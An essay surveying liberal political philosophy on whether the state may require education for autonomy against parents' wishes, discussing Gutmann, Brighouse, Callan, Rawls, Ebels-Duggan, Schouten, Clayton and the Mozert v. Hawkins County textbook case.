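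1. In a democracy, citizens should together decide what their society will become. Gutmann calls this "conscious social reproduction".
2. They can do this only if they are able to deliberate rationally about different ways of life and forms of society.
3. An education that represses this ability in some children shuts them out of a decision that belongs to them too.
4. Therefore neither parents nor the state may give such an education, and the state must see that every child learns to deliberate.

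Gutmann's limits apply to governments as strictly as to churches. A school board that makes children profess loyalty to the flag without letting them question it represses deliberation, just like a sect that keeps rival beliefs from its children. In *Educating for Individual Freedom and Democratic Citizenship*, Gutmann (2010) warns against educators who claim absolute authority over their "own" children and use them as "mere vehicles" for handing on power or culture.

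Gutmann's argument applies to private life only if, as she maintained in a 1995 article, judging politics and judging one's own way of life take the same skills. Even then, it depends on a demanding view of citizenship. Brighouse (1998), in *Civic Education and Liberal Legitimacy*, objects that a good citizen may choose to stay out of politics. He compares political influence to wealth, which egalitarians want to be equally available to everyone without insisting that everyone consume their share. Many closed communities avoid politics on principle, so Gutmann's argument is weakest in the cases where schooling is most disputed.

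Gutmann could reply that when a girl in such a community stays out of politics, her parents have made that decision for her. Brighouse would agree that she should have the opportunity to take part. But a lesson on how courts and elections work, with some practice in argument, might be enough to give her that opportunity, without having to address whether her church is right about God.

Schinkel doubts that democracy depends on autonomous citizens, since existing democracies have survived with few of them. The remaining claim, that education for autonomy would make a democracy more just or better run, is a weaker reason to override parents. He also wants evidence that the schooling would work. He cites a Dutch study of primary schools which suggests that children from different backgrounds do not always become more tolerant when they share a classroom, contrary to what autonomy liberals commonly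 assume.

### Consent that the state has shaped

A state that teaches children its own values faces another problem. Liberals hold that a government is legitimate only if its citizens could reasonably consent to it, and many add that most citizens should actually consent. Brighouse points out that actual consent counts for little if the government produced it by manipulation. A state could win unanimous support by putting a "loyalty drug" in the water supply, but nobody would think this showed that the state deserved support.

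Civic education can resemble the drug because it forms loyalties in children who cannot yet judge whether the state deserves them. Brighouse mainly criticizes William Galston, who had proposed teaching American children a "nobler, moralizing history" with a pantheon of heroes, although he expected careful research to vindicate a less flattering account. Galston thought few people would reach liberal commitments by rational inquiry. Brighouse replies that such lessons mislead future citizens about the institutions they will have to judge. He also thinks the lessons are imprudent, because in a free society some people will find out the truth and use it to stir up the rest.

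Gutmann's civic education does better, since it teaches children to think critically. But she, too, wants some values in place first. She argues that children must learn to be repelled by bigotry before arguments against it can persuade them. Brighouse accepts this as child psychology, but objects that Gutmann does not encourage pupils to examine the democratic values themselves later.

One might conclude that the state should give up civic education altogether. Brighouse thinks this would not solve the problem, because a government shapes its citizens' loyalties in many other ways, for instance by setting national holidays and publishing official histories. Even protecting people's rights encourages them to see themselves as holders of rights and to support the government that protects them. His solution is to give citizens the means to resist:

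1. A state is legitimate only to the extent that its citizens' consent is free and unmanipulated.
2. Every state shapes its citizens' loyalties to some extent before they can judge them, and civic education does so deliberately.
3. Consent formed in this way counts only if citizens have had a real opportunity to examine what they were taught.
4. Therefore a state that teaches its values must also teach children the skills and knowledge they need to question those values.

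The knowledge would include an accurate history of the country's institutions, some political ideologies that compete with liberalism, and the different ways political thinkers have dealt with disagreement. Pupils in a capitalist country would study socialist criticisms of property, and pupils in a socialist country would study the case for markets.

Schinkel finds a paradox here. If a state becomes legitimate only once its citizens are autonomous, it is not yet legitimate when it first makes them go to school to become autonomous. He suggests that a state might instead earn legitimacy over time by being just. Brighouse partly answers the paradox by treating legitimacy as a matter of degree. A government that has some claim to obedience can take steps to deserve more, though it risks that pupils who learn to criticise their institutions may reject them.

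The argument is strong as a restraint on governments. It is less effective against parents, because it concerns what makes a state legitimate, and a family or church is not a state. Brighouse says that a government which lets parents withhold these skills has denied their children the chance to consent properly. But a parent may fairly ask why her daughter should have to attend classes for the sake of the government's legitimacy, and a better reason would concern the daughter herself.

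### Ethical servility

In *The Great Sphere*, the philosopher Eamonn Callan (1997) asks whether parents who want to instil an unswerving identification with one way of life may veto teaching that helps their children understand ethical diversity. He regards parents' rights as no less important than children's, but denies that parents have a right to make their child ethically servile. An ethically servile child has a settled deference to another's judgement that keeps her from weighing her own values.

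1. A child is a separate person, and parents have no right to keep her judgement subject to theirs for life.
2. A child who grows up unable to weigh her parents' ideals against any others will be subject to their judgement in this way, even as an adult.
3. To avoid this, she needs at some stage to understand other ways of life well enough to take them seriously and to assess her own.
4. Therefore parents may not veto schooling that gives her this understanding.

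The argument is against servility, not religious upbringing in general. A small child who does as she is told is not servile, because nobody expects her to have values of her own yet. Nor is an adult who obeys a bishop after considering why bishops deserve obedience, or a nun who takes a vow of obedience after thinking hard about it. It doesn't matter how strongly someone believes or whether she stays in her church. A servile believer who leaves and immediately hands her judgement over to a guru is as servile as she was before.

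A contrasting case is a woman of forty who has never married because her father disapproved of every man outside the congregation. She cannot say what was wrong with them, and if a friend asks, she feels only alarm and changes the subject. Her father is dead, but she still defers to him. She may be content, and Callan concedes that lives without autonomy can be happy. But he describes parents who deny a child sovereignty over her own life as despots, even if benign ones.

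The American philosopher Thomas Hill had explained in 1973 why contentment does not settle the question. He imagined a wife who devotes herself entirely to her husband's wishes. She hardly forms any interests or ideals of her own, and when she does, she counts them as less important than his. She is glad to serve him and believes it is her proper role. Hill thought she was servile because she failed to appreciate her own standing as his moral equal. We would learn as little from asking her whether she minds as from Frieda Yoder's testimony.

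But Callan's test is hard to apply because good parents also make some lives unthinkable to their children, as Ebels-Duggan pointed out. The difference must be that a woman raised to reject selfishness can usually explain what is wrong with it and could recognise a mistake in what her parents taught her about it. So the question is whether she can assess the reasons for her values, which she may be able to do while remaining certain of them. Some believers will still object that even this limited requirement amounts to a rival creed, because they think faith is a gift that a person ought not to assess.

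Schinkel sorts arguments for compulsory education in autonomy into three groups, by whether they appeal to the good of society, the good of the individual or the intrinsic value of autonomy. He criticises Callan mainly under the third. Callan admits he cannot show that lives without autonomy contain nothing of distinctive value, and hopes only that the best conception of autonomy would exclude very few good lives. Schinkel replies that even a few would defeat the case for compulsion. This is a fair criticism of Callan's broader view, but it mostly doesn't apply to the argument from servility, which is about how one person may treat another and does not depend on autonomous lives being better than all others. Even Galston, who opposes compulsory autonomy, accepts a limit of this kind.

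The harder problem is evidence, because an official cannot see servility in a classroom, and a child who knows little about other faiths may still be stubborn enough to judge her own. The state can require lessons that make servility less likely, but Callan has to show that leaving them out usually makes children servile.

### Children who do not fit

Brighouse's other argument starts from the possibility that a child and her parents' way of life may simply not suit each other.

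1. Justice requires that every person have a real opportunity to live well.
2. To live well, a person must have a good way of life and must also endorse it "from the inside".
3. Some children grow up in a way of life that is bad, or in a good one that they cannot endorse.
4. These children can live well only if they find another way of life, and they are much more likely to find a good one if they can compare the alternatives rationally.
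5. Therefore the state should give every child the opportunity to learn how to do this, and the parents' preference is not a sufficient reason to refuse.

Brighouse gives the example of gay teenagers in the United States, who then attempted suicide at several times the rate of other teenagers. He suggests this may have been because many of them knew of nobody like themselves who was living a fulfilling life, and so felt that the world had no place for them. If that was the cause, a school could have helped by telling them about such lives. Their parents might have been loving people whose own way of life suited them well.

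The argument also explains why the lessons should be for everyone. Suppose two of the twenty children in a congregation will be unable to live as their parents do. Nobody can identify them at eight, and they may not know it themselves until they are grown. A school that helped only children who asked would miss those who had not yet realised they needed help. The other eighteen would attend lessons they might never use, much as most people who buy fire insurance never have a fire.

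Since the purpose is to help children who need another way of life, Brighouse argues only for facilitating autonomy. He compares this to teaching Latin, where the teacher wants pupils to be able to read the language but does not try to make sure they keep using it as adults. A school would teach children to recognise fallacies and weigh evidence. It would tell them in some detail about religious, non-religious and anti-religious views, and how people come to adopt or abandon them. It would teach that diversity exists without teaching that it is desirable. Believers might argue for their own faith in the classroom, because a child cannot properly accept or reject a faith without having heard an enthusiastic advocate for it.

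The line between facilitating autonomy and promoting it is harder to maintain in a classroom. Brighouse admits it is hard to teach a sport without suggesting that it is worth playing, and that children may need some confidence in their right to question authority before they can use the skills of autonomy. But the difference still affects what the state may demand. A girl who passes a course on world religions and never thinks about them again has received everything Brighouse says she is owed.

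An autonomous person also need not have chosen her values in the first place. Brighouse describes someone who became a socialist because of stories her beloved grandmother told her. If she later considers other political views and remains a socialist, she holds her belief autonomously. Parents may therefore teach a faith from birth, as long as the child eventually gets the means to reconsider it.

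### How much autonomy to require

Even advocates of requiring education for autonomy disagree about what it should give the child. In *The Demands of Liberal Education* (1999), Meira Levinson wants people to have virtues such as courage, and also to reflect on their beliefs and desires, try to resolve the inconsistencies that trouble them, and revise their preferences until they are truly their own. She doubts that children can achieve this within the family or in a school that shares the family's norms, so she wants schools to be somewhat detached from the home.

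Rob Reich, an American political theorist, asks for less in *Bridging Liberalism and Multiculturalism in American Education* (2002). People have what he calls "minimalist" autonomy if they can reflect independently and critically on their basic commitments and have a range of meaningful options. They need not have chosen those commitments or spend their lives examining them. On his view, parents might even teach their children at home, provided the state checked that the children were learning about other ways of life.

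The argument about children who do not fit supports a standard closer to Reich's than to Levinson's. Someone who cannot endorse her parents' way of life needs to be able to recognise this and assess the alternatives. She does not need courage and openness in every part of life, although they would help her. Levinson's standard needs a stronger premise that many parents could reasonably reject, such as that a reflective character is valuable in itself.

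### Burtt's defence of religious parents

Shelley Burtt, an American political theorist, accepts that children have an interest in becoming autonomous and that their interests should decide who has authority over them. But in articles from 1994 and 1996, which Brighouse discusses at length, she argues that the state should usually defer to religious parents. Her argument is harder for Brighouse to answer than one that appeals only to parents' rights. He holds that parents have authority because children generally do better under it, so he cannot dismiss evidence that children would do better if parents had more authority.

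In Burtt's view, liberals misunderstand what devout parents want. Most want to preserve a sense of the transcendent in a materialistic culture and to keep their children from temptation until the children are strong enough to resist it, not to make them intolerant. Burtt argues that a consistent moral upbringing gives children psychological resources they will need for any good life, and that a school that contradicts the parents may weaken those resources. Burtt adds that some religious lives may be possible only for people who were not exposed to secular alternatives too early or too insistently.

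Brighouse replies that the devout life cannot depend entirely on a sheltered childhood, because some adults from secular homes take it up. This is suggestive, but these converts may be unusual, and their conversion does not show that children raised in a devout life will still find it attractive after studying other ways of life.

Brighouse is more persuasive about people who leave. Burtt takes the number of Amish who leave as evidence that their parents have not made them unable to choose. Brighouse answers that the number shows how easy it is to leave but not how people decide. Commercial culture attracts children by means that have little to do with reasons, and a boy who leaves his church because of what he has seen in advertisements has not had much help in judging either way of life. If he had learned to compare ways of life, he might decide to stay, or he might leave with less bitterness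 and on better terms with his parents. If he does leave, he will compete for work with people who had a fuller education.

Burtt assumes that American parents cannot completely shield their children from the surrounding culture, and she concedes that if they could, the state would have a correspondingly stronger duty to provide an alternative. Her case for deference is therefore weaker for closed communities that manage to isolate their children than for devout families who live among other people. Brighouse admits that he cannot decisively refute her view. As a compromise, he is willing to defer in part to devout parents, hoping they will become less hostile to the education he recommends.

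### Whether the arguments justify compulsion

Schinkel concludes that none of these arguments justifies making autonomy-promoting education compulsory, and he thinks many of his objections also apply to Brighouse's more modest proposal. Brighouse argued that his case favours no conception of the good life because it relies on a claim about knowledge, that rational evaluation is a more reliable way of discovering the good than other methods. Schinkel calls this "a bizarre argument", because a government that may not act on controversial moral claims gains nothing by acting on an equally controversial claim about how people come to know moral truths. Ian MacMullen, who sides with Brighouse, compares favouring rational evaluation to preferring medicine to prayer when treating disease. But far more people trust feeling and intuition about how to live than trust prayer alone to cure an illness.

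Schinkel is right about this, and the claim to neutrality fails. But Brighouse's argument can rest on a weaker premise. A girl may learn by feeling alone that she cannot bear her parents' way of life, but she will still need to know what other lives exist and how to tell whether the people offering them are honest. Someone who trusts intuition above reason could accept this, since the girl cannot have intuitions about alternatives she has never heard of.

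Schinkel also objects that a modest increase in well-being cannot justify such a drastic intervention if people already live tolerably well. A habit of questioning one's deepest commitments might even make some people uncertain and depressed. This is a reason not to compel everyone to be reflective, but a weaker reason not to teach skills that pupils may leave unused. The objection also doesn't account for how unevenly the benefits fall. For most children in a contented community, the gain may be slight or even negative, but a child who cannot live as her parents do may have no chance of living well without this education.

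For this reason, Brighouse's argument about children who do not fit is the strongest. It relies only on the fact that some children will not suit the life chosen for them and that nobody can reliably identify them in advance. White's argument makes autonomy necessary for people who evidently manage without it. Gutmann's depends on how much citizens owe to politics, and Brighouse's other argument, about consent, mainly restrains the state. Callan's is the next strongest, since it identifies a wrong that even some diversity liberals recognise, but it covers only upbringings that actually make people servile.

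The argument still supports a duty to teach every child about other ways of life and how to compare them, but that duty alone would not settle whether eight grades of school are enough in Wisconsin. Schinkel observes that autonomy liberals who worry about children's well-being do not propose compulsory healthy diets, although a bad diet shortens many more lives than a sheltered education does. He suspects that they value autonomy for its own sake and mention well-being because it sounds less controversial. He also complains that both sides have seldom looked for evidence about what such schooling does. He warns that it may be easier to alienate children from their tradition than to enable them to judge it for themselves.

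## Political liberalism on schools and on parents, from 1993

Many arguments for requiring autonomy depend on claims about living well that devout parents reject. John Rawls wanted a liberalism that did not depend on them. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he considered religious sects that oppose modern culture and want to live apart from it, and asked what the state may require of their children's education. Schouten (2018) quotes his answer at length in *Political liberalism and autonomy education*.

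Rawls wrote that liberals who follow Kant or Mill may end up requiring schools to foster autonomy and individuality as ideals for most of life. A political liberal would ask that children learn such things as their constitutional and civic rights. They should know that the law protects liberty of conscience and that leaving a religion is not a crime. Otherwise they might remain in their sect as adults because they did not know their rights or feared "punishment for offenses that do not exist".

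If the couple with the fourteen-year-old daughter belonged to such a sect, Rawls would want a teacher to tell her that she will be legally free to leave, but he would not require the teacher to help her think about whether she wants to.

### Political and ethical autonomy

Neufeld (2020) explains in *Political Liberalism, Autonomy, and Education* that Rawls could ask for less because he separated two kinds of autonomy. Citizens have political autonomy if they share power over the laws roughly equally and can accept the reasons behind the most important ones. Ethical autonomy covers the rest of life. An ethically autonomous person reflects critically on her deepest beliefs and does not usually defer to religious or community leaders about them. Rawls wanted the state to secure political autonomy for everyone and to let citizens decide for themselves how much ethical autonomy matters. A woman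 who holds her faith simply because her family and church hold it can still vote, run for office and argue about taxes.

Political autonomy still requires a good deal of schooling. Rawls attributed two capacities to citizens, a sense of justice and the ability to form, revise and pursue an idea of a worthwhile life. Neufeld argues that schools must develop both. Pupils would learn how to use their rights and how to defend a political position with reasons that people of other faiths could accept. But the ability to revise one's idea of a worthwhile life sounds a lot like ethical autonomy. Several philosophers, including Schouten, think that Rawls's modest proposals for schools do not follow from his own principles.

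Rawls knew that lessons in citizenship might lead some children to value autonomy beyond their role as citizens. He did not think this was a reason to give them up, because any just constitution will make some ways of life easier to pass on than others, and he thought it futile to try to prevent that.

### The reading books of Hawkins County

An American court had already considered how much a public school may show to children whose parents object. Chief Judge Pierce Lively (1987) wrote the majority opinion in the case, *Mozert v. Hawkins City Board of Education*. Early in 1983, the school board of Hawkins County, Tennessee, adopted a series of Holt, Rinehart and Winston readers for grades one to eight. The schools used them to teach "critical reading", in which pupils evaluate what they read and compare the ideas in it.

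That autumn Vicki Frost, a born-again Christian with three children in the county's schools, found a story about telepathy, "A Visit to Mars", in her daughter's sixth-grade reader. She eventually spent more than 200 hours on the series and sorted the passages she objected to into 17 categories, counting 24 passages on evolution. She also objected to a poem that invited children to understand things by imagining themselves part of them, because she regarded imagination beyond the limits of Scripture as an occult practice. Another parent, Bob Mozert, complained about biographies of women who had won recognition outside the home. Frost said her main objection was to the series as a whole.

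At first the schools compromised. The principal of Frost's daughter's middle school let children leave the room during reading and work from an older textbook. In November 1983 the board voted unanimously to end all such arrangements, and schools briefly suspended several children who refused to read the books. Seven families sued. The trial judge ruled that the children could sit out the reading lessons and learn to read at home, and awarded their parents $51,531, largely for private schooling and the cost of the lawsuit.

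All three appeal judges voted to reverse this in August 1987, as Christianity Today's *Striking Down Textbook Rulings* reported. Judge Lively reasoned that the Constitution forbids a government to make people affirm a belief or do something their religion prohibits. The Jehovah's Witnesses who refused to salute the flag had faced that kind of compulsion, but the Hawkins County pupils only had to read and discuss stories, and they were free to give a biblical interpretation. Lively wrote that the case would have been different if the schools had made them say that all religions are "merely different roads to God". He thought the state could teach civil tolerance, by which people live and let live, but could not require anyone to regard other religions as equal to their own.

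Lively also had to explain why the Amish had won in 1972 and these parents should lose. He wrote that the Amish wanted to prepare their children for life in a separate community, whereas the Tennessee parents wanted theirs to learn every skill that modern life requires without being exposed to certain ideas. Tennessee already accommodated this wish by letting parents teach at home or use church schools, whose textbooks and curriculum the state could not regulate.

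Most of the families had done one or the other by then, though one pupil returned to public school because his family could not afford anything else. So the ruling made the readers a condition of free schooling, while parents who had money or time could do as they liked. It may also have given the children less contact with other views than the trial judge's compromise, which would have kept them in school for everything except the reading lessons.

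Judge Cornelia Kennedy agreed with Lively and added that she would have ruled for the schools even if the books had burdened the parents' religion. She thought schools had a compelling interest in teaching pupils to think critically about controversial subjects and reach their own judgements. Her reasoning is much closer to a defence of autonomy than anything in Lively's opinion.

### Whether civic education teaches autonomy anyway

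Amy Gutmann (1995), in *Civic Education and Social Diversity*, uses the case to argue that political liberals need not, and often do not, make more room for diversity in civic education than comprehensive liberals do. She reasons that citizens owe one another respect across deep divisions, which requires learning to understand and evaluate other ways of life. People use mostly the same skills to deliberate about their own lives. For example, a girl who has learned to evaluate a stranger's argument about abortion law can use the same skill on her pastor's sermon.

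Stephen Macedo, an American political theorist, starts from political liberalism and arrives at a similar curriculum. Writing about *Mozert* in 1995, he accepted that civic education burdens fundamentalists more than other people. In his book *Diversity and Distrust* (2000), which Neufeld quotes, he says that liberal institutions must shape people so that "liberal freedom is what they want". He expects civic virtues to spill over into the rest of life and thinks they should.

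Macedo can still call his reasons political, because he appeals to what keeps a free society going and not to the value of an examined life. Most political liberals accept that a policy may affect ways of life unequally if its justification favours none of them. But Rawls thought it essential that political principles apply directly only to a society's main institutions and leave churches to run their own affairs, and Neufeld points out that Macedo has given up this restriction. Parents who hear that schools intend to transform their child's whole moral outlook may not care much that the reasons are political.

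Neufeld uses the term "convergence thesis" for the claim that the two kinds of education are effectively the same. He and Gordon Davis rejected it in 2007 and described a class to show how the two can differ. Pupils hold formal debates on subjects such as abortion, assisted suicide and voting systems. They must support each position with reasons that citizens of any reasonable faith or philosophy could accept, and other pupils may raise a point of order if a speaker doesn't. A speech that defended same-sex marriage only on the ground that it maximises happiness would be out of order, but one that appealed to the free and equal status of citizens would be allowed. Pupils may also bring in their religion if they give sufficient public reasons too, and nobody asks them to examine whether it is true.

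Davis and Neufeld show that a teacher can aim at political autonomy alone. But Gutmann's claim is about the effect on pupils, and Davis and Neufeld concede that some pupils may go on to scrutinise their own beliefs. How many do so is an empirical question that neither side's arguments settle. The teacher's aim still matters to parents. The parents of the fourteen-year-old could more easily accept a class that taught their daughter to argue with her neighbours about the law, even if they knew it might lead her to question her church, than one that set out to make her question it.

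Eamonn Callan defends convergence in another way. Rawls explained disagreement among reasonable people by the "burdens of judgement", which include vague moral concepts and differences in experience. Callan argues that accepting these burdens requires more than agreeing to a list. A person who really accepts them will be inclined to examine the ethical ideas she grew up with, which is already a form of ethical autonomy. He therefore calls Rawls's distinction "bogus".

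Rawls denied that accepting the burdens of judgement requires anyone to become hesitant about her own beliefs. Davis and Neufeld suggest teaching children about the history of religious conflict instead of asking them to doubt. Other political liberals would drop the requirement to accept the burdens altogether, which is probably the best reply. A child could put her neighbour's errors down to sin and still refuse to use the law against him. Callan is right that she would not have accepted the burdens, but she would be treating her neighbour as a political liberal wants her to.

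### Ebels-Duggan's four models

Kyla Ebels-Duggan goes further than Neufeld. In *Moral Education in the Liberal State*, she argues that no single kind of school, not even one that tries to be neutral, can be justified to all reasonable citizens. She distinguishes four things a school might do.

1. Teach children their parents' worldview and keep other ways of life from them.
2. Teach children about many ways of life, while treating their parents' worldview as true or best.
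3. Present many worldviews neutrally, including the parents' own.
4. Teach a single worldview chosen by the state.

Ebels-Duggan rejects suppressing other views, because reasonable citizens value cooperating with people who disagree with them and can't pass that value on to children who have never heard of such people. She rejects a state creed because many reasonable parents could never accept it. Most liberals therefore favour presenting views neutrally, as the Hawkins County board seems to have been attempting to do.

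Gutmann thought that the *Mozert* parents confused exposing children to a belief with instilling it. Ebels-Duggan replies that the parents understood the difference. Good parents and teachers tell children about racism, including that some people still believe in it, and that it is wrong. This exposes children to one view while instilling the opposite. The *Mozert* parents said they would accept lessons on other beliefs if the teacher added that these beliefs were mistaken. On this reading, they wanted other beliefs taught in the same way, and they objected to even-handed lessons because these taught that religion is a matter of personal choice, which the parents believed to be false.

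The trial record only partly supports this reading. Frost said that her children could learn about other philosophies if someone also taught them where these were in error. But she also testified that some themes, including evolution, feminism and magic, could not be presented in any way without offending her beliefs, and that she did not want her children to make critical judgements where the Bible gives the answer. The judges also disagreed about the record, and Judge Danny Boggs suggested in a separate concurrence that the majority had decided the case on a different basis from the one the parents had argued. Ebels-Duggan aims to state the strongest version of the parents' objection, so her theory can survive if Frost was less consistent than that version, but it would be harder to use the theory to show that Frost herself should have won.

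The argument against neutral teaching depends on disagreement about which choices are matters of taste. Suppose a teacher presents nursing, carpentry and the army as equally good careers. This is neutral for most families, but a pacifist family believes that joining the army is wrong, and the lesson treats it as a matter of taste. The teacher can't avoid the problem by agreeing with the pacifists, since that would offend the other families. Similarly, a lesson that presents several religions evenly will seem false to parents who think only one is true, and perhaps also to atheists who think none deserves serious consideration.

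Ebels-Duggan accepts that a teacher can treat religions evenly without claiming that they are equally good, but doubts that young children can grasp the distinction. A seven-year-old would have to understand that her teacher talks as if the religions were equal without believing it. The problem gets worse if the teacher also shows pupils how to be charitable to views they reject, because a child may mistake charity for agreement.

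She concludes that the state should, within limits, let parents choose the worldview in which their children learn. She mentions regulated home schooling, vouchers, charter schools with a declared outlook, and exemptions like the one the *Mozert* parents requested, but does not say which would do this best. She expects such schools to teach respect at least as well as neutral ones, because a teacher who openly holds one faith can show pupils how to be fair to another, which a teacher who has to hide her convictions cannot do.

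Ebels-Duggan also denies that the second model violates children's autonomy. A religious school can teach autonomy, she argues, if that means being thoughtful about one's values. Autonomy might instead mean being able to treat every alternative as a real possibility for oneself. To this she objects, as she does to Feinberg, that a good upbringing rules some possibilities out. Reasonable people disagree about which ones, so a state that settles the question takes a side in their disagreement.

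Ebels-Duggan's argument is most convincing for young children. By sixteen, most pupils can tell an even-handed teacher from one who thinks all religions are equally true, so the case against a common school is weaker at the age when children are most likely to reconsider their upbringing. The argument also protects fewer communities than one might expect, because she defends parents who let their children learn about other ways of life. The Old Order Amish kept their teenagers out of high school largely to prevent this learning, and a closed community that hides the alternatives is using the first model, which she rejects.

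She also relies heavily on parents being reasonable. Reasonable parents, by definition, value cooperation with people who disagree with them, so she sees no reason to think they will teach their children disrespect. An official who has to approve a school cannot assume this about the particular people who run it, and would need a way to check.

A parent can be reasonable in politics while teaching a child things that will harm her. *The problems of liberal neutrality in upbringing* raises this as a dilemma for political liberals, who limit the doctrines a child may acquire only by requiring that she become a reasonable citizen. A boy whose parents teach him that doctors poison their patients might grow up to respect his neighbours' rights and vote conscientiously, and then die of appendicitis because he won't see a doctor. Ebels-Duggan would allow the state to override parents to keep a child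 safe and healthy, but this belief may not harm him until he is an adult.

### Autonomy without a ranking of ways of life

Schouten thinks political liberals can justify more autonomy education than Rawls and Neufeld suppose. She separates arguments for it based on the public good from those based on the pupil's own good. Political liberals have usually relied on the public good, because everyone has an interest in a stable and just society, whereas claiming that autonomy is good for the pupil looks like taking sides about how to live.

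The appeal to the public good has a limit that Schouten compares to herd immunity. Suppose a district has a thousand pupils, and its citizens will keep treating one another with respect as long as eight hundred of those pupils learn to engage seriously with other people's ways of life. If fifty families object, the district can excuse their children without harming democracy. All thousand pupils still need to learn how to argue from reasons that others share, but Schouten doubts that this alone makes anyone autonomous. The children of families that ask to be excused are also likely to have the least contact with other views. The state therefore needs a reason that concerns each child to justify requiring autonomy education for them.

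Her own argument starts from how political liberals measure advantage. A state that refuses to rank ways of life still has to judge how well off its citizens are. Rawls measured this by counting goods useful for almost any purpose, such as basic liberties, income and free choice of occupation.

1. These all-purpose goods benefit a person only if she can use them to lead a life that is good for her.
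2. The same life can be good for one person and bad for another.
3. Some children inherit a way of life that they cannot live well, and the state has no business deciding who they are.
4. Such a child can find a better life only if she is able to examine the values she inherited and revise them.
5. So the state should see that every child acquires this ability, though many will never need it.

Rawls held that a just state must secure the "fair value" of political liberties as well as the liberties themselves, because a right to run for office is worth little to someone too poor to get a hearing. Schouten likewise treats the capacity for autonomy as necessary for other goods to be worth having.

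Her argument resembles Brighouse's about children who do not fit their parents' way of life, but it does not depend on his disputed claim that rational evaluation is the most reliable guide to what is good.

Neufeld objects that how people revise their plans depends on what they believe. A devout Catholic deciding what to do with her life will draw on her faith and her church's teaching, unlike a secular humanist. Both are using the capacity Rawls had in mind, so it cannot require independent critical reflection. This is a good answer for a Catholic choosing between marriage and a convent, but it is less helpful to a woman whom Catholicism itself does not suit, because the standards she has learned to judge by come from the faith she needs to judge. Neufeld would have her school teach her that she is legally free to leave, but that would not help her decide how to live if she did.

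A stronger objection to Schouten's claim to neutrality is that an Amish father might agree that liberties and income are useless to someone leading the wrong life, but deny that any life outside the church could be right for his daughter. He would think that teaching her to look elsewhere endangers her without benefiting her. Schouten could answer that the daughter has an interest in being able to revise her values whether or not her father recognises it, because the interest follows from the project of finding fair terms for a diverse society. Ebels-Duggan would reject this answer because she thinks political liberals have to find out what their fellow citizens actually believe and offer reasons compatible with it. She says philosophers cannot work out the content of public reason in their offices.

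Schouten and Ebels-Duggan disagree about schools because they disagree about what makes a reason acceptable to someone. Under Schouten's standard, the state may tell a father that he shares an interest he sincerely denies having. Ebels-Duggan's standard is closer to the ideal of respect that attracts people to political liberalism, but she admits that sometimes no policy will meet it.

Frank Dietrich's argument concerns the range of options open to a child rather than whether a life suits her. He holds that modern society offers young people many more options than a traditional community does. But Amish life also offers some options that modern society does not, so a state that draws a teenager out of it can call the result an improvement only if it regards having more options as better. Dietrich thinks that judgment depends on an ideal of autonomous living that many citizens reject. He finds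 this ideal problematic as a basis for law and concludes that the state should largely leave fundamentalist communities to educate their own children.

Dietrich and Schouten are less opposed than their conclusions suggest. Dietrich criticises a duty to give children the largest set of options, which Schouten never defends. Her argument requires only that each child learn to tell whether her own life suits her, even if her options stay the same. Dietrich could still reply that this capacity tends to weaken closed communities, but Schouten would answer that a neutral state need only justify its policies neutrally and may accept unequal effects. Dietrich's criticism does weaken the case for Feinberg's right to an open future if that means a right to as many options as possible. A political liberal could drop the right, as Millum proposes, and appeal to the child's interests instead, but would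 then have to say whose account of those interests the state should use. Ebels-Duggan thinks reasonable people will disagree about these interests beyond a few basics such as food, safety and affection.

*Educating for autonomy* proposes a hybrid based on the capabilities approach, which judges a society by what its members are really able to do and be. The state would justify its institutions to adults in political terms but commit itself to autonomy in the fuller sense for children. Public schools would teach autonomy, out of respect for parents who do not value it. Devout parents would not have to teach something they reject, but their children might still learn it and leave.

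### Clayton's demand on parents

Neufeld, Schouten and Ebels-Duggan apply Rawls's principles to the state. Matthew Clayton's *Justice and Legitimacy in Upbringing* (2006) applies them to parents as well. Franklin-Hall's *What Parents May Teach their Children* (2019) disagrees with Clayton but sets out Clayton's argument carefully. It introduces the argument with a remark by the biologist Richard Dawkins, who finds it odd that people speak of Catholic or Muslim children when nobody would speak of a Tory or Labour child.

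Rawls thought that the kind of power the state has over citizens obliges it to give them reasons they can accept. Clayton argues that parents have the same kind of power over their children. Parents coerce their children, and may punish them in ways they could not punish anyone else. Children do not choose their family and cannot leave it for almost two decades. Parents also have a profound and lasting effect on what their children want and how well their children's lives go. Clayton argues that if these features oblige the state to avoid reasons that only some reasonable citizens accept, they oblige parents to do the same. A father who sends his daughter to bed at eight can appeal to her health, but if he sends her to confession, he has to appeal to a doctrine that she may reasonably reject when she grows up.

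Some critics reply that a small child has no considered convictions for her parents to override, so they can harm her autonomy only by hindering its development. Clayton answers that parents owe a justification to the adult she will become, who will look back on her whole life and may object to having been raised in a faith she thinks false. Feinberg also wanted to protect the future adult, but he worried that she might lack options. On Clayton's view, she could have every option and still have a complaint if other people had used her childhood to serve their own view of the good.

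Clayton concludes that comprehensive enrolment is wrong. He thinks parents should not baptise or confirm a child, or deliberately instil convictions specific to a particular religion or philosophy of life. They should foster her sense of justice and her ability to work out her own view of what is worthwhile. Most liberals are satisfied if she can leave her parents' religion as an adult, but Clayton thinks she should also be the one who decides whether to enter it.

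He gives two reasons why enrolment is worse than the alternative. It is manipulative and fails to respect the child as a separate person who will one day be her parents' equal. It can also make later reflection painful. A man who doubts the faith he grew up in may feel that giving it up would betray his parents or his own childhood, so he may reason badly about it or avoid the subject.

Clayton allows parents to reveal their views to their children and objects only to their using parental authority to instil them. This distinction is hard to apply to a four-year-old, who tends to believe whatever her mother tells her. In 2025 Hohl was still asking whether parents may even try to convince their children.

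Clayton does not want the law to enforce his principle on families, because officials would have to watch them and interfere with them to an intolerable degree. This reason for restraint is weaker for schools, which officials already inspect. Someone could accept it and still want the state to stop paying for schools that enrol children in a faith.

### Intimacy and neutrality

Galston has replied that passing on one's beliefs is part of living by them. Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift's reply depends less on the parents' own freedom. In *Family Values* (2014), they defend the family for the sake of the intimate relationship between parents and children, and argue that this relationship would suffer if parents did not feel free to share their deepest convictions. A mother who hides her morning prayers from her son, or changes the subject when he asks about God, withholds much of what would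 let him know her.

This is a good reason to let parents be open, but Clayton already allows openness. The son can know his mother well without having been baptised, and she can take him to church because she goes herself and wants his company, without intending to make him a believer. The reply works best against a strict reading of Clayton that would require a mother to monitor everything she did in case it was too persuasive. Franklin-Hall is also uneasy with the reply, because it leaves the question to a delicate weighing of intimacy against independence.

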